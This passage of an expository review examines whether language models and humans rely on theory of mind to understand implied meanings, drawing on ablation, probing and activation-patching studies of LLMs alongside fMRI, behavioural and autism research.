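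Ablation tests whether those units matter. The researcher switches them off, often by setting their activations to zero, and tests the model again. Switching off almost any units can lower a model's scores, so the researcher also needs to run a separate test with an equal number of other units switched off. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% without the chosen units and to 71% without the others, the chosen units matter barely more than the others.

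### Tom's keys and an old bus schedule

Franke and colleagues, including Jennifer Hu from the 2023 experiment, used localization and ablation to test whether models rely on the same units for theory of mind and pragmatics. In one of their stories, Tom drops his keys in a bowl by the door and goes for a run. While he is out, Mia moves them to a desk drawer. The model must choose whether Tom will look first in the bowl or the drawer.

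In a control story, a transit agency printed a bus schedule last month and yesterday moved Route 9 an hour later. The old paper schedules are still in circulation, and the model has to choose whether Route 9 departs earlier or later on the printed schedule. This story and Tom's both require the reader to keep outdated facts apart from current ones, but only Tom's involves a belief. A unit that responds much more to stories like Tom's may therefore be involved in reasoning about minds.

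The researchers had GPT-5 write 1,400 such items, modelled on materials from brain-imaging studies. The items fall into four groups:

- stories about beliefs and desires, with controls about outdated pictures and documents, physical causes, and descriptions of people and things
- lies and ironic remarks, with sincere and meaningless remarks as controls
- economic games, with a question about what a player believes or a control question about the payout
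- decisions that knowingly endanger someone else, with accidents that harm only the person deciding as controls

They recorded activations at the last token before the answer and selected at most 1% of a model's units in eight ways, using different groups of stories or combinations of them. Some selections pooled all the controls, while stricter ones compared the mental-state stories with each kind of control separately and used the smallest difference. For comparison, they also ablated the same number of units that had responded most similarly to mental-state and control stories.

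### Scores across 48 models

Before looking inside any model, Franke and colleagues tested 48 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets, including the stories from 2023. Average accuracy on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.68, so differences in theory-of-mind accuracy account for about 46% of the variation in pragmatic accuracy (0.68²).

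Some models are better overall. To account for this, the researchers tried to predict each model's pragmatic accuracy from its size, whether it was tuned, and its accuracy on one other type of test. The predictions were better when that test measured theory of mind than when it was either of two general language tests, one on choosing the more grammatical of two sentences and the other on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

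This could be because the two abilities share some mechanisms, but there are other explanations. Theory-of-mind and pragmatics questions both tend to involve following a short story about people, which the general language tests hardly require. The 48 models also include many sizes and tuned versions from the same few families, so they provide less evidence than 48 unrelated models would.

The researchers found no difference in average accuracy between the two kinds of test either, and they count this as evidence for shared mechanisms. It adds little to their case, because the interval around the estimated difference of −0.03 ran from −0.74 to 0.67, and average accuracy depends on how hard the chosen datasets are.

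### Switching the units off

The ablation experiments covered 20 models, each tested on datasets where it normally beat chance. The table gives Franke and colleagues' estimates for some of the eight selections. Higher numbers mean more harm, and an asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Stories used to find the units | Harm to pragmatics | Harm to pragmatics beyond that of control units | Harm to general language |
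|---|---|---|---|
| All eight selections, averaged | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.13* |
| Economic games | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Beliefs and desires, pooled controls | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.20* |
| Beliefs and desires, strict | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.18* |
| Moral decisions | 0.16 | −0.08* | 0.08* |
| Lies and irony, pooled controls | 0.23 | −0.05* | 0.03* |
| Lies and irony, strict | 0.16 | −0.13 | 0.03* |

On average, ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered the models' accuracy on both pragmatics and theory of mind, and lowered it more than ablating the control units did. Franke and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that the two abilities share units that affect the models' answers.

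The average effect is small, however. If the estimates are in log-odds, as is usual for this kind of statistical model, a pragmatic accuracy of 70% would fall to about 63% without the theory-of-mind units and about 65% without the control units. Much of the average also comes from the units selected using economic games. Excluding that set lowers the average extra harm to pragmatics from 0.07 to about 0.01. Removing the game units harmed general language as well, so they aren't specific to social reasoning. The best evidence for shared units comes from those selected using stories about beliefs and desires, because removing them did clear extra harm to pragmatics and no clear harm to general language.

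The experiment did not establish greater harm to pragmatics than to general language. The estimated difference was 0.17, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.41, so the true difference could be substantial or zero. Some of the shared units may therefore be ones that a model needs to read any text.

Ablating the units selected using the stories about lies and irony did no more harm than ablating the controls, and with the strict selection it did less. This was the most surprising result, because those stories are the closest to pragmatics and their units should matter most for it. Franke and colleagues describe the result as puzzling.

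The format of these items may be part of the explanation. In every item, the model has to classify a remark as literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless, so the right answer is always "ironic" for ironic stories and "literal" for sincere ones. The model's activations just before it answers may differ between the two kinds of story mainly because it is about to produce a different word. The selected units were concentrated in the last layers, which would fit this explanation.

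The researchers also tested 13 models on a task with no people in it, where the model reads what several boxes contain and completes a statement about one of them. Ablating the units found with the belief stories or the games harmed this kind of entity tracking about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. The effect on analogies was less consistent, so the ablation didn't damage everything equally. These units may help a model keep track of what is where and who did what. Readers need to do this both to find Tom's keys and to understand why a boy blames the dog for a broken vase.

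The ablation experiments also left out the most informative kind of pragmatic test, the EPITOME stories about "some", in which speakers have checked either all of a set or only part of it. These stories were in the 48-model comparison but are not in the lists of datasets for ablation, which included only tests on which the models beat chance. The results therefore show what the units contribute when the usual interpretation is correct, but not whether a model uses them to adjust its interpretation to what a speaker knows.

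### Why other searches gave different results

Franke and colleagues adapted their method from a 2025 study by Badr AlKhamissi and others, which did not find strong evidence of theory-of-mind units. That study used only ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories. Ablating the units found with language materials reliably impaired language in all ten models, but ablating the supposed theory-of-mind units hurt only some of them.

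In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the search in 11 language models with tougher comparisons. On three false-belief tests, ablating the theory-of-mind units hurt performance no more than ablating random units or the units with the lowest activation. Ablating units found by contrasting hard and easy arithmetic hurt theory-of-mind performance more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did.

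Franke and colleagues may have found an effect because they used a larger set. With only 20 stories, accidental differences in wording can influence which units stand out. But they did not compare their units with random ones or with units found using arithmetic, and their effect might not hold up in those comparisons.

Researchers can also select units by their estimated effect on the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this with pairs of nearly identical problems. For example, the correct description of Ali's feelings changes from "joyful" to "sad" when "just won" becomes "just lost". They scored each neuron as follows:

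score = (activation on original − activation on altered version) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the change and also influences the answer. Han and colleagues identified the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks of different kinds shared 3.0%. Ablating the neurons for one social task lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for tasks of other kinds.

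This is better evidence than the earlier searches that large models have some specialised machinery for social reasoning, although the effect was smaller for social reasoning than for the other three kinds of task. It doesn't show whether the neurons used for pragmatics overlap with those for social reasoning, those for language, or neither, because none of the 46 tasks involved irony, indirect requests or implicature. The language tasks tested grammar, word forms and word meanings.

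### How a model keeps track of a belief

To study belief representations more directly, Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang trained probes on the attention heads of small models (about seven billion parameters) reading false-belief stories, in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). Many heads carried information about whether a statement was true from the viewpoint of an all-knowing reader. Most carried none about whether the main character believed it, but probes on some heads in the middle layers predicted this with over 80% accuracy. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that belief representations become more reliable with model size and instruction tuning.

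Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how models use such information. In a story like theirs, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the process works roughly like this:

1. As the model reads, it tags the people, containers and drinks as first or second in the story.
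2. Alongside each drink, it stores the tags of the person and container that go with it.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their tags to find the tag of the matching drink, which is "second".
4. It then uses that tag to retrieve the word "coffee".

The evidence comes from activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In another story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the prompt from the tea story into the coffee story. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so the model had already retrieved the word by then. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer".

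The tagging account predicts the answer "beer", even though it is wrong for both questions. Carla's drink comes first in the tea story, so moving its tag, "first", into the coffee story makes the model retrieve the first drink there, which is beer. The patching shows that the model uses the tag to find the answer, whereas a probe might have shown only that the tag was present.

So far, the model could simply be tracking who filled what. Prakash and colleagues then added sentences about whether one character could observe the other. If Carla can't see Bob, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what she believes is in the bottle. The researchers took the activations for the visibility sentence from a story in which she can see him and copied them into a story in which she can't. The answer changed from "unknown" to the drink, but only when they copied from roughly layers 10 to 23. Something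 in the model therefore connects what a character can see with what the character believes, and it affects the answer.

That comes close to an explicit mental-state representation that nobody built in. But the stories are simple and state outright who can see whom, and the researchers analysed only items the model had answered correctly. The questions are also about beliefs, not about what anyone meant by a remark.

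The mechanism may not be specific to beliefs, either. Many of the attention heads that Sahin and colleagues found tracking outdated beliefs and photographs in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also track outdated copies in computer code. In Python, if a is a list, "b = a" gives the same list a second name, so any change to the list appears under both names. "b = a.copy()" instead makes a separate copy, which keeps its old contents when the original changes, like a belief that has gone out of date.

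To test whether the overlap matters, Sahin and colleagues calculated how activations in 22 heads differed between outdated and up-to-date cases, and added that difference while the model answered questions about beliefs. The difference from photographs shifted the model's relative score for the two answers by 23.2 points, compared with 20.9 for the difference from beliefs and 15.6 for the difference from code. Transfer from beliefs to code was weaker. On code questions, the difference from beliefs had only 36% of the effect of the difference from code.

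These results suggest a problem with using photographs or bus schedules as controls. Subtracting the model's response to the bus schedule from its response to Tom's keys removes whatever the two share, which may include much of what the model uses to answer. This method can find only the part specific to beliefs, if there is one. Sahin and colleagues say their results leave open whether the models also have belief-specific processes.

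This doesn't necessarily conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that social reasoning and code rely on largely separate neurons. They studied neurons rather than attention heads, and most of their social tasks concerned emotions, relationships or norms rather than outdated beliefs. A model could use the same heads to retrieve an old location and an old value, but different neurons to recognise gratitude and do arithmetic.

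### From a decodable belief to a used one

A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to how a model interprets a remark. Stories about ignorant speakers often contain words such as "left" or "away", and a probe that detects those words will seem to detect ignorance. The model may also represent what the speaker knows but not use it, as text-davinci-002 may have done with indirect requests.

More elaborate ways of reading activations have similar limits. In *CoSToM* (2026), one copy of a model reads a dialogue, and a second copy receives the first copy's activations and answers questions about the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions. Because the second copy is itself a capable language model, it could infer what a speaker wants from other information in the activations, even if the first copy had not done so.

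Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. When Zhu and colleagues pushed activations in the directions their probes had found, the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks changed. Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, used a related technique to raise Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. But after the intervention, their probes also detected more activity related to emotions and less related to analytical thinking. An intervention can change several things at once, so a better score doesn't show that a representation of belief was responsible.

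*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) sets a stricter standard for a different pragmatic problem, in which a model has to respect a constraint instead of taking a shortcut. The researchers copy activations from a prompt that states the constraint into two other prompts, one where the constraint applies and one from which they have removed it. Where the constraint applies, copying must raise the odds of the correct answer over the shortcut by a factor of more than about 2.7. Where it doesn't, the odds must not change by more than that factor in either direction. This requirement rules out interventions that push the model toward the same answer regardless of the situation.

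A test of speaker knowledge could use the same approach. It would also need a measure of interpretation, and *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) provides one. The researchers add up the probabilities of continuations that fit each reading of an idiom, then calculate how much an intervention changes each total. For the cold room, R could be the total probability of continuations that treat the remark as a request:

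ΔR = R after the intervention − R before it

The experiment could go as follows:

1. Write two versions of the broken heater story that differ only in whether the speaker was there when the heater failed. Confirm that the model finds a request more likely when the speaker was absent.
2. Use direct questions, such as whether the speaker knows about the heater, to find activations that affect the model's answers about the speaker's knowledge.
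3. Copy those activations from the version with the unaware speaker into the version with the aware one, and calculate ΔR.
4. Repeat this with activations from a story in which the speaker doesn't know about a broken radio, and with random changes of the same size.

If R is 0.7 for the unaware speaker and 0.4 for the aware one, copying the relevant activations should raise the aware speaker's R towards 0.7, while the radio and random changes should leave it near 0.4. The model's output should also still state that the heater is broken. Otherwise, the intervention may have changed the model's representation of the heater, and not just its representation of what the speaker knows.

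The researchers should also copy activations from earlier in the text, where the story describes what the speaker saw. By the last token, the model may already have computed an interpretation, so copying from there could transfer the answer itself, as it did with the word "tea".

If the intervention changed both the model's answers about the speaker's knowledge and its interpretation of the remark, that would be good evidence that the model uses what the speaker knows to interpret the remark. If only the answers changed, the model would have a representation of the speaker's knowledge but not use it for interpretation. If the model's interpretations depended on what the speaker knew but no such intervention changed them, the model might be relying on narrower associations, or the researchers might have looked in the wrong place. Nobody appears to have published this experiment.

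## What studies of people show about the need for mentalizing

A language model that understood speakers without theory of mind would show only that such understanding is possible. People might still reason about the speaker, because they can and it works.

Models also learn from far more text than people do. Someone who took in 50,000 words a day for 80 years would reach about 1.5 billion words, while the Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, roughly 20,000 times as many. A pattern that a person would meet once in a lifetime could appear thousands of times in that training text, so a model may succeed by using patterns that people never have the chance to learn. But people also learn from faces, tones of voice and what happens after a remark, so having fewer words to learn from doesn't prove that they need theory of mind to make up the difference.

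Hauptman, Blank and Fedorenko (2023), in *Non-literal language processing is jointly supported…*, suggest using language models to find out which kinds of non-literal language may require extra mechanisms for inferring mental states. But a model that succeeds may have learned such mechanisms from text, so studies of people provide more direct evidence.

### Three components of pragmatic ability

The questions in the 2023 experiment came from a much larger study of how people differ, *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use* (Floyd, Jouravlev and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 776 people each did about eight hours of comprehension tasks. If people who do well on irony also tend to do well on indirect requests, the two tasks probably draw on a shared ability.

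Factor analysis is a standard way to look for such abilities. With three of them, it treats a person's score on a task as

score = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + λ₃F₃ + error

F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the person's levels of the three abilities, and each λ, called a loading, measures how strongly the task depends on one of them. If the abilities are unrelated and the scores are standardised, two tasks that each load 0.6 on the same ability and 0 on the others will correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations.

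The tasks formed three groups, which involve knowledge of social conventions, causal reasoning based on knowledge of the world, and intonation. In an example of intonation from MIT News' *When it comes to language, context matters*, someone who says "I wanted blue and black socks" and stresses "black" implies that the black ones were forgotten. According to *A tripartite structure of pragmatic language abilities*, an earlier version of the paper, the groups first appeared among 376 people, after controlling for IQ, and largely reappeared among 400 others. The second round also ruled out that the intonation tasks grouped together only because people heard them instead of reading them.

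Text can convey most of what the first two components require, since writers often describe how people behave and what causes what. It conveys intonation poorly. A writer can put "black" in italics or mention that a character spoke drily, but these cues give the reader part of the interpretation that a listener would have to work out from the speaker's voice. The text-only tests given to models therefore cover at most two of the three components.

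The earlier version gives indirect requests and irony as examples of social conventions. The other assignments in this table are based on what the items require of a reader.

| Task from the 2023 experiment | Likely component | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect requests, irony | Social conventions | Named in the earlier version |
| White lies, conversational maxims | Probably social conventions | The reader has to know what people avoid saying openly |
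| Coherence | Probably causal reasoning | The reader judges whether one event could lead to another |
| Metaphor, humour | Unclear | Some items depend on facts about squirrels or pies, others on what people find apt or funny |

Mentalizing could still play a part even though none of the three components is called theory of mind. The researchers named the components after seeing which tasks went together, and the one they call social conventions could include skill at working out what speakers want. Including separate theory-of-mind tests in the analysis would help to settle this.

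Factor analysis also detects only abilities in which people differ. Everybody needs to see the page to do a reading test, but in a group with good eyesight, vision would not emerge as a component. Similarly, if nearly everyone could do the mentalizing that these tasks required, it could be essential and still not show up in the correlations. MIT News reports that the researchers hope to use brain imaging to find out whether the components correspond to known systems for language and theory of mind.

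### Brain activity during non-literal language

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses changes in blood flow to estimate which parts of the brain are active. To find the theory-of-mind network, researchers compare activity during stories about false beliefs with activity during stories about outdated photographs. Others later used the same stories comparison on language models. To find the language network, researchers compare activity during sentences with activity during lists of made-up words.

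Hauptman and colleagues combined the results of 74 fMRI experiments, which had 1,430 participants in total. Each experiment compared non-literal language with a more literal control, and the experiments reported 825 locations where activity peaked. Because the language and theory-of-mind networks lie in slightly different places in different people, they used maps of each network based on hundreds of individuals. Each map gives the share of people in whom a location responds especially strongly to the task that identifies the network. A location with a value of 0.4 for language and 0.1 for theory of mind is therefore more likely to belong to the language network.

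The peaks had an average value of 0.19 for theory of mind, 0.17 for language, and 0.11 for a third network that supports demanding tasks such as holding several things in memory. Where the experiments agreed most closely, the peaks formed six clusters, four mainly in the language network and two in the theory-of-mind network. People's brains therefore seem to use both networks for non-literal language, with no sign that it needs much extra general mental effort.

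The meta-analysis does not show which kinds of non-literal language need which network. Hauptman and colleagues saw no clear difference between the kinds that contributed to the language clusters and those that contributed to the theory-of-mind clusters, but there were too few studies of each kind for a proper comparison. They also point out that non-literal sentences may activate the language network more just because they are harder to process.

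*Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* (Paunov, Blank and colleagues, 2022) separated language from mental states by using materials that contained one, the other or both. The 43 participants heard stories and conversations about people (both), watched silent films about people (mental states only), or listened to an explanatory text (language only). The researchers correlated each person's brain activity over time with the average of everyone else's. If a brain network tracks something in the material, its activity should rise and fall at the same moments in different people.

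Activity in the theory-of-mind network tracked the material about people, whether or not it contained language, but tracked the explanatory text only weakly. Activity in the language network tracked all the spoken material, including the explanatory text, more closely than the silent films. These results count against the idea that people engage in full-scale mentalizing whenever they understand a sentence. They are less of a problem for Sperber and Wilson, who propose a specialised mechanism for understanding speakers, because a network identified using false-belief stories might not include that mechanism.

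Other imaging studies differ on where the boundaries between these networks lie. *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network*, a meta-analysis of 561 studies, found that understanding sentences and stories activated several of the same regions as mentalizing without words. But averaging across people can blur neighbouring networks together, so this overlap is compatible with Paunov and colleagues' results. Forbes Schieche and colleagues, in *Pragmatics partially segregated from Theory of Mind*, examined people at rest and found that the pragmatic network is partly separate from the theory-of-mind network.

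### What happens in the brain during irony

Wittmann, Ceravolo and colleagues (2026), in *Neural integration of affective prosodic and semantic cues*, played short French dialogues to 45 people in a scanner. In a sarcastic version, one character says that a player lost a lot of money in the lottery, and the other replies in a negative tone, "He is lucky." In a version that uses irony as praise, someone has won a lot of money, and the other character replies in a positive tone, "He is unlucky." In the sincere versions, the tone matched the words.

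In one experiment, ironic remarks engaged brain areas involved in speech and in theory of mind. Tone also seemed to affect people's ratings more than words did, which suggests that a text-only test of irony leaves out a lot. However, tone always matched the situation in the dialogues (negative for losses, positive for wins), so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of tone and situation.

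The evidence on scalar implicature is harder to interpret. In *What a picture selection task can tell us about scalar implicature processing?*, Tehan and Shetreet (2025) compared a weak word that invites an implicature, such as "some", with a strong one that doesn't. Of the brain regions they had selected from earlier studies, only one, near the front of the midline, responded differently to the two. In *At the heart of human communication*, Bambini and Lecce (2025) cite this as evidence that the theory-of-mind system helps derive scalar implicatures. But the region includes part of the anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers also associate with control over competing responses, so the participants may have been thinking about the speaker or choosing between two interpretations.

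### Why activation doesn't establish necessity

Someone who hears a sarcastic remark may understand it from the tone and only then think about why the speaker is annoyed. fMRI averages activity over several seconds, so it may not distinguish thoughts that led to the interpretation from thoughts that followed it. The content of the materials can also prompt mentalizing. As Paunov and colleagues note, a reader may think about minds to work out what a speaker intends or because the text is about people with beliefs and feelings, and a story about an ironic father gives the reader both reasons.

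In *Intracranial recordings reveal high-frequency activity in the human temporal-parietal cortex*, Soni, Overton and colleagues (2024) placed electrodes directly on the brains of patients who were awake during surgery. In most of them, high-frequency activity related to non-literal language was stronger at a site often linked to theory of mind than at nearby sites. The researchers conclude that activity there plays a crucial role, but a recording can't show what would happen without that activity. They also had usable data from only four patients, and the literal question always came last, so question order could have affected the results.

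Researchers have to disrupt a brain region to show that it is necessary, just as they have to ablate units in a language model. Brain injuries provide some of this evidence. Early studies linked trouble with non-literal language to damage in the right hemisphere, but several later ones found similar or greater trouble after damage to the left. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that left-sided damage causes such obvious problems with words and grammar that subtler ones may go unnoticed. These studies mostly compare hemispheres, each of which contains parts of several networks, so they can't isolate the role of theory of mind. Hauptman and colleagues recommend stimulating precise locations instead.

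### One implicature, two ways of reaching it

Behavioural experiments can test more directly whether a listener takes the speaker's view into account. Katsos and Kissine (2025), in *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations…*, review a series of these experiments that used cards with pictures of fruit. The listener sees four cards, but the speaker sees only three of them. The speaker asks for "the card with pears". One of the shared cards shows pears and another fruit, and the card hidden from the speaker shows only pears.

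A listener might reason that a speaker who wanted the mixed card would have mentioned the other fruit, and so choose the card with only pears. This is an implicature, but it ignores that the speaker doesn't know the pears-only card exists. A listener who considers the speaker's view chooses the mixed card.

Most children aged five to seven chose the card with only pears, although all had passed a false-belief test. They could attribute beliefs and draw implicatures, but usually didn't combine the two. Adults mostly chose the mixed card, but ignored the speaker's view in 20 to 25% of their responses. In one experiment, they took that view into account 93% of the time when the task required no implicature, but 75% when it did. In a pilot study with a live partner who typed politely worded requests, almost no adult ignored the speaker's view.

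Katsos and Kissine conclude that "implicature" and "irony" describe how words relate to meanings, and that people can arrive at the same kind of meaning by different processes. The same person may mentalize in one conversation and not in another. But they use "mentalizing" loosely, to cover any grasp of another person's perspective. Ruling out a card the speaker can't see may not require representing what the speaker believes.

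They describe similar results for irony. In one story, David is sure his friend will do well in her exam. She can't answer most of it, then leaves him a message saying it "went smoothly". Participants had to judge whether David would take this as ironic. He shouldn't, because he doesn't know what happened. But when participants had to answer quickly, they tended to say that he would, relying on what they knew themselves.

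In another experiment, participants had to work out whether someone who said "You know how much I like physics!" wanted a physics book. Knowing the speaker's preferences made them more accurate but slower. When the speaker used an ironic tone or facial expression, participants answered faster but no more accurately, and the facial expression led to more mistakes. People therefore have quick ways to detect irony that require little thought about the speaker but are less reliable.

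Adults can also take a speaker's knowledge into account when the words mean nothing to them. In *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* (Bohn and Frank, 2025), a cartoon animal stands between two tables. One has a single toy, and the other has an identical toy and a different toy. The animal turns to the table with two toys and asks for the "dax". A listener can infer that it wants the different toy, because it could have asked for the other kind more clearly by turning to the table with only one toy.

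In an experiment with 40 adults, 67% of choices followed this inference. The figure was 51%, about what guessing would produce, when a barrier hid the single toy from the animal, and 45% when the toy appeared only after the request. The 67% is only moderately strong evidence that people did better than chance, but the corresponding figure was 80% in the researchers' first experiment, with 57 adults. Together with Trott and Bergen's experiments on indirect requests, these results are good evidence that adults often use what a speaker knows.

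In all these experiments, mentalizing changes the answer only because the speaker and listener have different information. When they have the same information, a listener who relies on their own view will usually interpret the remark correctly. In that sense, whether a listener needs to mentalize depends at least as much on the situation as on whether the remark is an implicature or a joke.

### What autism research shows

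Autism has been central to this debate because many autistic people find theory-of-mind tests difficult. If understanding implied meanings always required theory of mind, the same people should also struggle with every kind.

Studies of people have produced mixed results on the need for theory of mind. In *The Contribution of Grammar, Vocabulary and Theory of Mind in Pragmatic Language Competence*, Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos (2017) explain these results by distinguishing linguistic pragmatics, which requires only grammar, vocabulary and knowledge of conversational norms, from social pragmatics, which also requires theory of mind. For example, a child who sees that all the apples are in the boxes can reject "Some of the apples are inside the boxes" by knowing that "all" would have been more informative. Because the child and the speaker can see the same apples, the child hardly needs to consider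 what the speaker knows.

In their example of social pragmatics, David puts eggs into a cake mixture without removing the shells, and his father says, "What a clever boy you are, David!" A child who doesn't consider what the father thinks might conclude that he really believes David is clever.

Much of the evidence for linguistic pragmatics comes from work by Courtenay Norbury. She compared autistic children with and without language impairments, non-autistic children with language impairments, and typically developing children of the same age. Both groups with language impairments had trouble with metaphors and idioms, but autistic children without language impairments did as well as typically developing children. Language skills and knowledge of the world predicted performance, but theory of mind did not.

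Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos also cite a meta-analysis of figurative language in which Kalandadze and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between autistic and typically developing groups with similar language ability. This suggests that language skills explain much of the difference found elsewhere, but a non-significant result doesn't rule out a remaining difference.

Autistic people also do about as well as others at noticing that "some" is a poor choice when "all" is true. The studies that found this did not measure theory of mind, so they can't show how much it contributed. *The Understanding of Scalar Implicatures in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* suggests that verbal intelligence and mental flexibility may matter more than theory of mind here.

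The results for irony are different. Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos report that autistic and typically developing children who pass false-belief tests are more likely to understand it. According to Katsos and Kissine, autistic people can accurately identify sarcasm when they have only two options and the speaker uses a marked tone. When tone doesn't reveal the answer and they must consider the speaker's perspective, they perform at chance. In the card experiments, autistic adults took the speaker's view into account less than other adults did, even when no implicature was involved.

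Later reviews broadly support the distinction. *Opening New Worlds of Meaning*, a review of figurative language in autism, reports that autistic people are relatively strong in linguistic pragmatics but have marked difficulty with social pragmatics. It also notes that many autistic children can work out non-literal meanings by analysis or memory when given them as language puzzles. But good language skills may not be enough for longer tasks. *Language in autism* describes findings that they don't overcome difficulties with storytelling. It also mentions a different explanation, that autistic people tend to interpret remarks in isolation instead of combining them with their context.

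Researchers also disagree about what low scores on theory-of-mind tests mean. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* notes concerns that many of these tests assume non-autistic norms of social behaviour and so may be unfair to autistic people. If the tests underestimate autistic people's theory of mind, then autistic people's success with metaphors is weaker evidence that understanding metaphors doesn't require theory of mind.

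Even with perfect tests, autistic children's success at understanding metaphors would be limited evidence. An autistic child who has difficulty with theory of mind may still have understood a metaphor by thinking about the speaker. If a child understood it without mentalizing, that would show that people can do so, but others might still ordinarily rely on mentalizing to understand the same metaphor.

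### The evidence by phenomenon

Language skill and knowledge of the world seem to be enough to understand many metaphors and idioms. In a meta-analysis that Bambini and Lecce describe, children's understanding of metaphors was related to their theory of mind, but the relationship faded towards the age of ten. It was stronger for metaphors about people's mental characteristics than for those about physical ones. Theory of mind may therefore help children learn to interpret metaphors, or help with particular metaphors, but adults may not generally need it.

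Language skill seems to be enough to understand scalar implicatures when the speaker and listener can see the same things. When the speaker has seen less than the listener, the listener has to take that into account to get the right answer, though people don't always do so.

People can probably understand conventional indirect requests, such as "Can you turn on the heater?", with little or no mentalizing. What the speaker knows affects how adults interpret hints such as "It's cold in here", but the differences between readers suggest that many of them interpret hints without considering the speaker's knowledge.

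There is some evidence that people use mentalizing to understand white lies and other deception. In *The Ability of Patients With Schizophrenia to Comprehend and Produce Sincere, Deceitful…*, theory of mind helped to explain how well patients dealt with deceit. But some tests of white lies may not require theory of mind, since a familiar plot may reveal the motive.

**Irony.** The evidence on whether understanding irony requires mentalizing is mixed. Brain imaging, the studies of false-belief tests and the results from autistic people all support a role for theory of mind. But in the same study of schizophrenia, theory of mind did not explain how well patients understood irony, and the researchers advise caution in using irony to measure mentalizing. Bambini and Lecce also describe research in which children's understanding of sincere, ironic and deceitful remarks seemed largely independent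 of theory of mind. That result also conflicts with the finding on deceit.

Differences between the tests could explain some of this. A listener can recognise sarcasm from a tone of voice, or from praise for an obvious disaster, without working out what the speaker believes. Telling sarcasm from a sincere mistake or a kind lie is harder, because all three can use the same words about the same event. David's father might be mocking him, might have missed the eggshells, or might be trying to make him feel better, depending on what his father knows and wants David to think.
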